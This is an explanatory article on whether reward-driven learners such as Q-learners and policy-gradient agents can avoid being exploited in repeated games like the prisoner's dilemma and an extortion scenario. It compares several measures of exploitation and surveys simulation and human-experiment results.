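# Can reinforcement learners escape exploitation in repeated games without added mechanisms?

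## Repeated games and agents that learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards actions that have brought it more reward. This works well when the reward comes from a fixed source, such as the score in a puzzle. It is less obviously safe when another player controls part of the reward, because that player can then influence what the agent learns.

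In Paul Christiano's essay *Implicit extortion*, one player asks another for 100 dollars every day and launches a cyberattack against it whenever it refuses. The first player never states a threat. Suppose each attack does 150 dollars of damage. The second player learns only from its own rewards, so it learns to pay, because paying costs 100 dollars and refusing costs 150. A person would recognise the extortion at once, and would also worry about becoming known as someone who pays.

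The agent here is a *plain learner*, which maximises its own material payoff (what it actually gains), learns from the rewards it experiences, and treats other players as part of its environment. Whether it can escape this kind of exploitation without an added mechanism depends on the game and the learning rule, so both need spelling out.

### The game

A *stage game* is a single round in which each player picks an action, and the combination of actions determines everyone's payoff. In a *repeated game*, the same players play the same stage game over and over. Repetition matters because each player sees what the others did and can reward or punish it in later rounds.

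Future payoffs usually count for less than present ones. A payoff that arrives k rounds from now is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. A steady payoff of x per round is then worth x/(1 − γ) in total, so with γ = 0.9, a steady 3 is worth 30. The discount factor can also represent the probability that the game continues after each round. In *Evolution of Conformity in Social Dilemmas*, each round has a fixed probability of leading to another, and a probability of 0.9 gives ten rounds on average. A known last round would change the problem, since nobody can punish anything done in it.

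The stage game used from here on is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. These are the most common values in the literature, according to *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*. Defecting earns more in any single round whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), yet both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Taking turns defecting earns each player an average of 2.5 per round, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

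A strategy for the repeated game can depend on the whole history, but much of the theory considers strategies that depend only on the last round. Such a *memory-one* strategy is defined by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* counts 16 memory-one strategies in which every probability is 0 or 1. Three of these will come up repeatedly. *Always-defect* defects in every round. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. *Pavlov*, also called win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its own last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. Here it also cooperates in the first round.

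| Last round (own move, other's move) | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Always-defect plays | Tit-for-tat plays | Pavlov plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3 | 3 | D | C | C |
| C, D | 0 | 5 | D | D | D |
| D, C | 5 | 0 | D | C | D |
| D, D | 1 | 1 | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat is famous for winning both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but its reputation may be a bit inflated. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) re-analysed the first tournament in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* and concluded that the result depended on the tournament's design, the criterion for success and the exact payoffs. Pavlov's reputation comes from evolutionary simulations in Nowak and Sigmund's *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), where it did better than tit-for-tat. One of Pavlov's advantages can be checked in the table. After one player defects by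 accident, two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating until another accident, while two Pavlov players both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation.

When γ = 0.9, tit-for-tat holds up against an opponent who only wants a high payoff, but Pavlov does not. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating forever is worth 30, alternating between defection and cooperation about 26.3, and defecting forever only 14. Against Pavlov, cooperating forever is also worth 30, but defecting forever yields 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which is worth about 31.1. Pavlov's own payoffs then alternate between 0 and 1.

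This weakness of Pavlov depends on the payoffs. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) give a condition for Pavlov to be stable when two copies of one learner play each other. The discount factor γ must exceed the extra payoff from defecting on a cooperator divided by the extra payoff from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. With the payoffs here, that ratio is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, so no discount factor below 1 is large enough. Any result in which learners settle on Pavlov under this condition must therefore come from a game with a weaker temptation to defect.

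A pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that mutual always-defect is one equilibrium, and that mutual tit-for-tat is another if the players are patient enough, and gives both players a higher payoff. Which equilibrium two learners reach depends on how they learn as well as on the payoffs.

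### Q-learning

Q-learning keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every situation s (the *state*) and every action a. Each entry estimates the total discounted reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. In the version that Bertrand and colleagues study, the state is the outcome of the last round. There are four possible outcomes and two actions, so the learner stores only eight numbers.

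Each round goes as follows. The agent looks up the current state and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. With a small probability ε it takes the other action instead. This is *exploration*, and without it the agent could abandon a good action after one unlucky try and never find out. (Some writers use ε for the chance of picking an action at random from the full set, which with two actions halves the rate of actual departures.) The agent then receives a reward r, observes the new state s′, and changes one entry of its table:

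Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The term r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the action's value, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state. The *learning rate* α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

Suppose α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, both players cooperated last round, and the agent now explores by defecting. The other player cooperates, so the agent earns 5, and the new state is "I defected, the other cooperated". Let the old estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation be 28, and let the highest estimate in the new state be 20. The fresh estimate is 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 23, so the old estimate moves from 28 to 28 + 0.1 × (23 − 28) = 27.5.

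The agent received the highest payoff in the game, but its estimate of defection's value fell. The method is working as intended, because the agent has learned from earlier rounds that it landed in a poor state. A learner that remembers the last round could discover in this way that defecting against tit-for-tat is a mistake. However, it would have to detect a difference of only 0.7 using noisy estimates. Permanent cooperation is worth 30, and defecting once before returning to cooperation is worth 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3.

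An agent that cannot see the last round has only one state, so it learns a single value for each of its two actions. It can still learn to pay the extortionist, because the damage follows each refusal immediately. However, it cannot learn to retaliate, which requires acting differently depending on what the other player did.

### Policy gradient

Policy gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the probabilities of the actions directly. With two actions, one number θ is enough. In the opening example, let the probability of paying be

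p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

so that θ = 0 means a 50% chance of paying, and a higher θ means paying more often. The agent draws an action at random from these probabilities and observes the return G, meaning the reward that follows, discounted if it is spread over several rounds. It then updates:

θ ← θ + α (G − b) × (1 − p) if it paid

θ ← θ − α (G − b) × p if it refused

Here b is a *baseline*, typically the average reward so far. The update makes an action more likely if its reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below. The factors 1 − p and −p are the slopes of each action's log probability with respect to θ. With these factors, the average update moves θ in the direction that raises expected reward.

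Suppose an agent starts at θ = 0 with α = 0.01. Paying gives a reward of −100 and refusing gives −150, so the baseline is their average, b = −125. The agent refuses and is attacked. The update changes θ to 0 − 0.01 × (−150 + 125) × 0.5 = 0.125, which raises the probability of paying next time from 50% to about 53.1%. If the agent had paid instead, its reward would have been 25 above the baseline, and θ would have risen by the same 0.125.

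Averaged over both actions, the change in θ is α p(1 − p) times the difference between the two rewards, which here is 50, the amount the agent saves by giving in. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the agent is undecided and about 0.01 when it pays 99% of the time. A policy gradient learner needs no separate ε because its choices are already random, but as it becomes more certain, its choices become less random and it learns more slowly.

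### When the environment is also learning

The standard convergence proof for Q-learning assumes that the environment is *stationary*, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same distribution of consequences. This assumption fails when other agents are also learning because, as Meulemans and colleagues explain, the environment changes from any one agent's point of view when the others update their strategies. The agent also influences that change, because the others learn partly from its actions.

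In the comments under *Implicit extortion*, one reader compares paying an extortionist to carrying an umbrella, since both are learned responses to something unpleasant. The reply is that rain falls whether or not anyone would respond with an umbrella, whereas an extortionist acts because it expects a response. Neither learning rule above can represent this difference.

Changing conditions also leave estimates out of date. With α = 0.1, a Q-learner needs 22 updates of an entry before the old value's weight drops below a tenth. If the agent tries the action only when exploring, with ε = 0.1, those updates take around 220 visits to that state, and the other player may have changed again by then.

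An experiment with people shows how much the other player's speed of learning can matter. In *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games*, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006) had 198 participants play 20 prisoner's dilemma games of ten rounds each, with a new partner for each game. For some participants, mutual cooperation always paid each player 10.5 cents. For others, it gave each player a 10.5% chance of winning a dollar, which is worth the same on average. Although everyone could see their partner's moves perfectly, players with the noisy payoffs hardly learned to cooperate.

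Noise alone only slows learning. When 172 other participants switched partners after every round, cooperation fell to around 10% within 20 rounds when payoffs were certain, but took 180 rounds to fall that far when they were noisy. In the repeated game, by contrast, a partner who is slow to cooperate makes cooperation less rewarding, so there is less to learn from. This feedback loop needs only two players who respond to what they earn, so it can arise between people even though they are not Q-learners and bring plenty of other reasoning to such a game.

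### Credit for delayed consequences

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which earlier action caused a later reward. In the opening example, the attack follows the refusal, so the two are easy to connect. It is harder to trace the main harm from paying, which is that other players may find out that the agent pays and start making their own demands.

Suppose this costs the agent 10,000 dollars, 100 days from now. With γ = 0.9, the discounted loss is only 27 cents today, while paying saves 50 dollars immediately. With γ = 0.99, the discounted loss rises to about 3,660 dollars, which seems enough to make refusing the better choice.

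It doesn't, because the agent still has to connect the loss to its cause. Q-learning passes information about delayed rewards back through the intervening states, one step per update. That works if the states record what matters, but a state consisting of yesterday's move does not record a reputation built up over months. When the new demands arrive, they hurt the agent both on days when it pays and on days when it refuses, so the comparison between the two actions remains 100 against 150. An occasional exploratory refusal will not repair the reputation either, so the agent never experiences what happens when it is known to refuse. Christiano adds that these losses build up over a longer period than the one over which the agent adjusts its policy, too long for a traditional reinforcement learner to trace them back.

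The same difficulty applies when an agent tries to change how the other player behaves. Many learning agents play in *episodes*, which are blocks of rounds, and update after each batch of episodes. Meulemans and colleagues describe ordinary, "naive" learners as crediting an action only for rewards within the same episode. If the agent refuses to pay and the other player learns from this to stop asking, the benefit comes in later episodes, so the refusal gets no credit for it.

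## What counts as being exploited, and what counts as an added mechanism

The agent that pays 100 dollars a day to avoid a cyberattack seems plainly exploited. Other cases are less clear. Suppose two players can divide 10 units in every round. The proposer either offers the responder a whole number of units from 1 to 9 or makes no offer. The responder sees the offer and accepts or refuses it. If it accepts, the proposer keeps the rest. Otherwise both get nothing. A single round of this is close to the *ultimatum game*. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Decoding fairness* that people who play the ultimatum game prefer fair divisions, contrary to the prediction of orthodox economics.

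Now suppose the proposer offers 1 in every round, whatever the responder does, and the responder is a plain learner. Accepting earns the responder 1 and refusing earns 0, so it learns to accept, and the proposer keeps 9. Whether this counts as exploitation depends on which of four measures one uses.

### Four measures

A player's *security level* is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. To find it, take each strategy available in a round, work out its worst possible result, and pick the strategy whose worst result is best:

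security level = max over own strategies [ min over the other's strategies (own payoff) ]

In the prisoner's dilemma the security level is 1, because defecting never earns less than 1 and cooperating can earn 0. In the division game the responder's security level is 0, because the proposer can decline to make an offer. *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) describes a "safety" criterion, which requires a learning algorithm to earn at least its security level, minus a small margin, against any opponent. The responder meets this criterion because it earns 1 per round, which is above its security level.

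*Regret* compares what the learner earned with what it would have earned by playing its best single action throughout. If the learner played a₁, a₂, … and the other player played b₁, b₂, …, then after T rounds

regret = max over a [ Σ u(a, bₜ) ] − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

where u is the learner's payoff and both sums run over all T rounds. By this measure, the learner is exploited if its average regret per round does not shrink to zero as T grows. Say the responder refuses 20 offers before it settles on accepting. Its regret is then 20 units, which is 0.2 per round after 100 rounds and 0.002 after 10,000, so it passes here too.

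*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) defines the *Stackelberg value* as the most the other player can earn in a single round by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a random one, before the learner picks its best response. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) calls a learning algorithm *manipulable* if there is some game in which the other player can beat this value by an amount per round that does not shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) constructs an auction that does this to a common type of learner. It gets the learner to bid high by giving the item away early on, then charges very high prices near the end.

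In the division game, the proposer's Stackelberg value is 9. It commits to offering 1, and the responder does best to accept. The responder therefore passes again, although this is a bit hollow, because 9 is the highest payoff in the game and no responder could fail. (If the proposer could also offer 0, the responder would be indifferent between accepting and refusing nothing. The value would be 9 if it refused and 10 if it accepted.)

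A player can also get more than its Stackelberg value even when the learner loses little. In one of Hartline's examples, each time the learner picks the wrong action, it loses ε and the other player gains 1, and ε can be arbitrarily small.

The last measure is the learner's *share of the joint gain*. Each player's gain is what it gets with an agreement minus what it would get without one, and the learner's share is its gain divided by the total. The responder gets 1 of the 10 units, so its share is a tenth. The split is about as lopsided in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), where a worker produces 10 dollars of value an hour, needs 2 to subsist and receives 3. The worker gains 1 dollar and the employer gains 7, so the worker's share is an eighth.

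How small a share must be to count as exploitation is a matter of judgement. One possible benchmark is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains. If both players value every unit equally, this means an even split. With ten units, for example, 5 × 5 = 25, while 1 × 9 = 9. But judging by share alone can identify the wrong party as the exploiter. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the hiker receives 99.9% of the joint gain, yet the seller seems to be the exploiter.

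### Where the measures disagree

The responder has escaped exploitation by three of the measures and not by the fourth. Two other cases make the disagreement worse.

| | Accepting 1 unit of 10 | Paying 100 to avoid a 150 attack | Always cooperating with tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff vs security level | 1 vs 0 | −100 vs −150 | 3 vs 1 |
| Regret per round | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Other's payoff vs its Stackelberg value | 9 vs 9 | 100 vs 100 | 3 vs 1 |
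| Own share of joint gain | 1/10 | No joint gain | 1/2 |

The player who pays the extortionist does better than its security level, which is −150 because the attacker could attack every day regardless of payment, and refusing would then limit the damage to 150. The payer also has no regret, because on any given day refusing would have cost more. The attacker earns exactly what it could get by committing to attack after a refusal. Three of the four measures therefore fail to detect the clearest case of exploitation in the table. There is no joint gain to share, since the money only changes hands.

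The payer's regret of zero also depends on the attack coming in the same round as the refusal. If the attack came in the next round, regret would be calculated with the attacker's peaceful moves held fixed. That would leave out the retaliation and give the payer a regret of 100 per round.

This is also why cooperating with tit-for-tat scores so badly on regret. Tit-for-tat cooperated in every round, and defecting against those same moves would have earned 5 per round instead of 3, even though tit-for-tat would not have kept cooperating with a defector. Crandall makes this comparison over 20 rounds, with the payoffs used here divided by five. In the payoffs used here, always cooperating earns 3 per round and always defecting earns 1.2, but only the cooperator has regret. The Stackelberg measure gives a wrong result for a related reason. In a single round, the best response to any commitment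 is to defect, so a committed player can earn at most 1. Two players who always cooperate each earn 3, so the measure counts them as exploiting each other.

Crandall's remedy is to take the other player's reactions into account. *Disappointment*, also known as policy regret, is how much more the learner would have earned by playing its best available strategy, given how the other player would have responded to it. Disappointment can differ between cases with identical records of play. Suppose the responder accepts 1 unit in each of 1,000 rounds. If the proposer would never have offered more, the responder's disappointment is zero. If the proposer would have switched to offering 5 after ten refusals, refusing the first ten offers and accepting the rest would have earned 4,950 units instead of 1,000, so the disappointment is 3.95 units per round.

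Disappointment seems closer to what people mean by exploitation, but it is a poor standard to hold a learner to. The learner cannot compute it while playing an unknown opponent, and Crandall proves that no algorithm is guaranteed to avoid it. The proof uses an opponent that rewards one particular sequence of 100 moves, which the learner has no way of knowing, and punishes every other sequence.

There is less room for disagreement in *zero-sum* games such as chess and poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Holding the other player to its Stackelberg value is then the same as earning one's own security level, and there is no joint gain to divide. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses the standard term for such games, *exploitability*, which is how much a best-responding opponent wins against a strategy beyond the value of the game. Even in these games, a learner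 that passes on average can still lose something in total. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that an opponent who knows the update rule of a standard no-regret learner can collect a surplus that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constant factors, that is 100 units after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

### Loss, hard bargaining and extortion

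A learner can lose payoff without being exploited. A Q-learner that explores with ε = 0.1 keeps refusing a tenth of the proposer's offers forever, so its regret stays at 0.1 per round. But the proposer also loses 9 units with each refusal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers hold that an exploiter must benefit at the other party's expense. Nobody benefits from these refusals, so the learner's losses are an ordinary part of learning.

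Threats are harder to classify because they are also common in bargaining. The post *extortion and trade negotiations* distinguishes extortion from bargaining by comparing outcomes with a default, which is what would have happened without the threat. In extortion, the target ends up worse off than the default if it gives in, and also if it resists and the extortioner carries out its threat. Doing so also hurts the extortioner, so its only reason to carry out the threat is to make the target give in. The cyberattack meets this definition. The proposer in the division game is only driving a hard bargain, because a responder who refuses gets 0, the same as if nobody had approached it.

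Agreeing on the default is difficult. When a company wants to cut wages, the union may take the default to be current pay, while management may take it to be a profitable company. Fairness does not settle which default to use either, because, according to the post, one can extort fair treatment from somebody.

The discussion of the cyberattack example produced a test that avoids some of this. The test is whether you would be better or worse off if others expected you to pay. You would be worse off if you were known to pay extortionists, because you would attract more of them, but better off if you were known to pay for hamburgers, because people would sell them to you.

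In the division game, the result of the test depends on which offers the responder is expected to accept. A responder is better off if others expect it to accept reasonable offers, since otherwise they may not make any. It is worse off if they expect it to accept 1 when they would have offered 4. So the deal is a trade, but being known to accept so little is a weakness.

One commenter objected that the line between trade and extortion is not clear. A hamburger seller says "pay or you don't get the hamburger", someone else says "pay or I'll lock your storage unit", and in both cases people pay only if they expect to be better off than if they refused. For a plain learner, this objection is right. Suppose a very hungry customer values a hamburger at 55 dollars and can buy it for 5. Buying is worth 50 and not buying is worth 0. Paying the extortionist is worth −100 and refusing is worth −150.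 The gap is 50 in both cases, so a policy gradient learner that starts from the same point and uses the average reward as its baseline makes identical updates and learns to pay both the seller and the extortionist.

The distinction is still meaningful. As with the rain and the umbrella, it depends on how the other side would behave if it expected a refusal, which the learner's comparison of rewards leaves out. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, draws a similar line in law, where a threat is coercive only if the threatened act would not have happened if no threat had been possible.

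### Where the plain learner ends

A *setting* is anything that leaves the plain learner's three defining properties unchanged: its material goal, its learning from experienced rewards, and its treatment of others as part of the environment. The learning rate, the exploration rate, memory of the last round and a high discount factor are all settings. If refusing an offer of 1 reliably brings an offer of 4 in the next round, a Q-learner with memory of the last round and a high discount factor could discover this from its own rewards, without an added mechanism.

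A learner can therefore care about the future and still be plain. The buyers that Braverman and colleagues study, for example, value learning because it benefits them later, but they do not consider how today's bid might change what the seller does tomorrow.

An *added mechanism* breaks one of the three properties. In the division game, a designer could alter the responder's reward by subtracting half the gap between the two players' payoffs. The reward for accepting 1 would then be 1 − 0.5 × 8 = −3, and the agent would learn to refuse, but it would no longer be maximising its material payoff. A fixed rule, such as refusing anything below 3, overrides what the agent has learned from its rewards. A commitment does the same and also binds the agent in advance, for example through a contract that makes it forfeit any payment below 3. If the proposer knows about the contract, it has a reason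 to offer more.

The agent could also model how the proposer learns, instead of treating the proposer as just part of the environment. The best-known algorithm of this kind is LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes it, a LOLA agent has an explicit model of its opponent and takes into account how its own actions will affect the opponent's next update.

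Replacing the learning rule with one that has a stronger regret guarantee is a borderline case. The agent still cares only about its own payoff, learns only from experience and has no model of anyone, so it is plain by the definition. But not every learning rule has such a guarantee. Hartline gives the example of *follow the leader*, a rule related to Q-learning without states, which always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. An opponent can arrange the payoffs so that this rule earns nothing, while playing either of its two actions every round would have earned about half the maximum.

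The choice of guarantee also matters a great deal for the Stackelberg measure. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) calls an algorithm non-manipulable if the other player gains nothing in the long run by varying its play instead of repeating one strategy, which may be random. With a single learner, a no-regret algorithm meets this condition exactly when its swap regret vanishes. Swap regret measures how much more the learner could have earned by replacing each action it used with another, chosen separately for each action. A designer who picks such an algorithm for this reason has added protection without adding a mechanism in the strict sense. If protection depends on that choice, it does not carry over to an ordinary Q-learner.

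## How plain learners fare on their own

### Opponents that never change

Always-defect is the easiest opponent for a plain learner, because it plays the same way whatever the learner does. Defecting earns 1 in every round and cooperating earns 0. A Q-learner cannot get stuck on cooperating if its starting estimate for defecting is above 0, because repeated payoffs of 0 pull its estimate for cooperating towards 0 until defecting has the higher estimate. The learner then ends up at its security level of 1.

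A plain learner loses some payoff before it escapes exploitation. For example, a Q-learner with a single state, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 might start with both of its estimates at 30, the value of permanent mutual cooperation. Each time it cooperates and its opponent defects, its estimate for cooperating falls by 1%. That estimate has to fall to about 10, the value of permanent defection. This takes around 110 rounds of cooperation, and the learner loses 1 unit in each.

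Exploration reduces the learner's payoff more in the long run. If the learner keeps exploring with ε = 0.1, it earns 0.9 per round forever, while always-defect averages 1.4 because it gains 4 whenever the learner cooperates. Exploratory refusals hurt both players in the division game, but here the opponent gains from the learner's exploratory cooperation. The usual remedy is to reduce exploration over time. In one common schedule, the learner picks a random action with probability e^(−βt) in round t. Half of those random picks are cooperation, so the learner loses about 1/(2β) units over the whole game. With β = 0.001, that is 500 units, or 0.005 per round after 100,000 rounds.

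A policy gradient learner also learns to stop cooperating, but more slowly. With α = 0.01 and a 50% chance of cooperating at the start, it needs about 10,800 rounds on average to bring that chance down to 1%, and by then it has lost about 560 units. Its total loss keeps growing, but so slowly that the loss per round approaches zero.

Tit-for-tat does react to the learner, but by a fixed rule, and all that matters to it is the learner's last move. This leaves three plans that could be the best reply:

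- always cooperating, worth 3/(1 − γ)
- always defecting, worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ)
- alternating, starting with a defection, worth 5/(1 − γ²)

Steady cooperation does at least as well as always defecting when γ is at least 1/2. It does at least as well as alternating when 3(1 + γ) ≥ 5, which requires γ to be at least 2/3. Steady cooperation is therefore the best reply only when γ is at least 2/3. The learner does best to alternate when γ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and to defect forever when γ is below 1/4.

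A Q-learner needs memory of the last round to learn this reliably. A policy gradient learner can do so without memory if it credits each move with the next round's reward as well as the current one. Let p be the learner's probability of cooperating. Tit-for-tat copies the learner's last move, so it also cooperates with probability p. Cooperating lowers the learner's expected reward by 1 + p in the current round and raises it by 4 − p in the next, because tit-for-tat then cooperates instead of defecting. Near full cooperation, the loss is about 2 and the discounted gain is about 3γ, so the gain exceeds the loss when γ is above 2/3, the same threshold as before.

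If the same learner counts only the current round, it learns to defect, because cooperating lowers its payoff in that round and the benefit comes later. Tit-for-tat then defects too, and both earn 1 per round. The learner gets its security level and has no regret, although it could have earned 3 per round.

### Two copies of the same learner

A copy of the learner is a harder opponent because it changes whenever the learner does. Bertrand and colleagues prove that two Q-learners can still get from always-defect to Pavlov. Their proof assumes that the players share one table of estimates and that the temptation to defect is weaker than with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If mutual cooperation pays 4 instead of 3, for example, Pavlov is stable for any discount factor γ above 1/3, such as 0.6.

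Let the starting estimates after mutual defection be 5 for defecting and 4 for cooperating. After mutual cooperation, let them be 8 for defecting and 7 for cooperating. Without exploration, play goes through three phases:

1. Both players defect and earn 1 per round. Their estimate for defecting after mutual defection sinks from 5 towards 2.5. Once it drops below 4, they start cooperating after mutual defection.
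2. They now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, a pattern that Bertrand and colleagues call *lose-shift*. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 8 towards 5.3. Once it drops below 7, they start cooperating after mutual cooperation too.
3. They cooperate in every round, and the estimate for doing so rises from 7 towards 10, so nothing pulls them away.

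The starting values must be optimistic, but within limits. With these payoffs, the estimate for cooperating must start between 2.5 and 5.3 after mutual defection, and between 5.3 and 10 after mutual cooperation. The second estimate must also start above the one for defecting after mutual defection. When Bertrand and colleagues broke any one of their conditions in simulations, the learners did not reach Pavlov.

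The result is a bit less impressive than it sounds. Without exploration, two copies of a learner always make the same move, so neither ever learns what happens when it defects against a cooperator. Pavlov's punishment of such a defection is left over from the always-defect strategy they started with, not learned.

A second theorem covers learners that explore. If the exploration rate ε and the learning rate α are small enough, the learners reach either Pavlov or lose-shift with high probability, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. In simulations with ε = 0.2, none of the learners cooperated. A version that used a neural network instead of a table also reached Pavlov after about 6,000 updates, but it had first trained against a random player. Bertrand and colleagues say the main limitation of their proof is that the learners share a table.

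With the original payoffs and γ = 0.9, exploration would undermine Pavlov, since defecting against a Pavlov player gives a slightly higher payoff than steady cooperation. Usui and Ueda show in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* that among memory-one strategies without randomness, only Pavlov, always-defect and *grim trigger* can be best replies to themselves in every state. Grim trigger cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round. It is stable under these settings, but two players who use it never leave mutual defection, so learners that start by defecting cannot use it to reach cooperation.

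### Q-learners and people in the same games

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) measured how often ordinary Q-learners cooperate, which proofs about chosen starting values do not establish. They tested twelve versions of the prisoner's dilemma and compared the results with human play. In every version, a player received 50 for defecting on a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating with a defector. The versions differed in the payoff for mutual cooperation (32, 40 or 48) and the discount factor (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95).

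For each version of the game, Kasberger and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners. Each learner had its own table, remembered one round and explored less over time. Once the strategies had settled, the researchers froze them and recorded another 1,000 rounds. The human players faced other people, and in their games the discount factor became the chance of another round. The human data for eight versions came from earlier laboratory studies, and the researchers recruited 240 participants for the other four. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves, with Q-learners first and people second.

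| Discount factor | Mutual cooperation pays 32 | Pays 40 | Pays 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 21 | 3 / 45 |
| 0.75 | 0 / 19 | 0.4 / 60 | 31 / 68 |
| 0.9 | 9 / 36 | 39 / 80 | 66 / 89 |
| 0.95 | 38 / 52 | 55 / 83 | 60 / 88 |

People cooperated more than the Q-learners in all twelve versions of the game, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. At low discount factors, the Q-learners hardly cooperated. Impatience explains only part of this, since cooperation can be an equilibrium in every version except the one with a discount factor of 0.5 and a reward of 32. With a discount factor of 0.75 and a reward of 40, people cooperated 60% of the time and the Q-learners almost never did.

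The comparison is imperfect because people changed partners between games, while each Q-learner kept the same partner throughout. But when Kasberger and colleagues rematched Q-learners in groups of ten, cooperation fell below 10% in all but two versions, so keeping the same partner had not limited their cooperation.

More exploration had mixed effects. With fifty times as many random visits to each entry of the table, the Q-learners overtook people in cooperation by 2 to 4 percentage points when the discount factor was 0.95 and the reward was 40 or 48. In most other versions, they cooperated less than before, and 92% of them ended up always defecting when the discount factor was 0.95 and the reward was 32.

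People mostly used tit-for-tat and grim trigger, but when the reward was 48 and the discount factor was at least 0.9, more than half of the Q-learners learned lose-shift, the pattern from the second phase of the proof. Two lose-shift players cooperate in only half of the rounds.

Low cooperation does not by itself mean that a learner is being exploited, since two learners that always defect both earn their security level, the most each can guarantee itself. Frozen strategies, which no longer update, are more worrying because they can earn less than that. A frozen lose-shift player facing always-defect alternates between cooperating and defecting, and earns an average of 18.5 when it could guarantee itself 25. Frozen Pavlov does no better. A learner that kept updating would eventually switch to defecting, but it would lose this protection if it stopped learning.

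### Unequal outcomes between identical learners

Two identical learners can also settle on an unequal arrangement. Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019), in *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, modelled two players with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each player has one probability of cooperating after the other cooperated and another for after the other defected. Both players gradually adjust these probabilities in whichever direction raises their own long-run payoff, assuming the other's strategy stays fixed.

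Fujimoto and Kaneko ran the model from 10,000 combinations of starting probabilities. Some runs ended in mutual cooperation and some in mutual defection. In others, one player cooperated more than the other and earned less. Both players followed the same learning rule and differed only in their starting strategies, yet small differences at the start could lead to very different outcomes.

Their equations let us work out an example, the following pair of strategies, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy. Many such pairs exist, and after a small disturbance, learning settles on another nearby.

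| | First learner | Second learner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after the other cooperated | 90% | 45% |
| Cooperates after the other defected | 47% | 7% |
| Cooperates overall | 60% | 30% |
| Average payoff | 1.42 | 2.92 |

The first learner earns less than half as much as the second, but it is already playing its best reply. If it always defected, the second learner would cooperate only 7% of the time, and the first learner's payoff would fall to 1.28. If it always cooperated, it would earn 1.36. The second learner rewards cooperation just enough to make some of it worthwhile, although nobody designed it to do so.

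This kind of outcome requires the gain from defecting to be larger against a cooperator than against a defector. With the payoffs here, the gains are 2 and 1. A learner therefore gives up less by cooperating when the other player defects often, which makes the exploitation easier to sustain. When Fujimoto and Kaneko raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 4.5, the gain from defecting against a cooperator fell to 0.5, and every run ended in full cooperation or full defection.

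The model's players know exactly how to adjust their strategies to raise their payoffs, whereas a Q-learner has to learn from noisy samples, and the noise may push it out of a fragile equilibrium. Still, the model shows that one player can exploit another without being cleverer or using a different learning rule.

Unequal roles can produce a similar gap. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi designed a competitive game in which both players would earn the same at equilibrium, where each must randomise. The first player's highest payoff comes from the action it should play most often, while the second player's comes from an action it should play only a third of the time. A learner that favours the action with the largest payoff therefore plays it too often in the second role.

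Griessinger and colleagues simulated a Q-learner, a *fictitious play* learner and an "influence" learner. The fictitious play learner responds as if the other player will keep choosing each move as often as it has so far. The influence learner, the most sophisticated of the three, also estimates how its own moves change the other player's behaviour, so it is not a plain learner. Each pairing played 100 games of 100 rounds. When both players used the same method, the first player earned more on average. The second player earned more only when its method was much more sophisticated than its opponent's.

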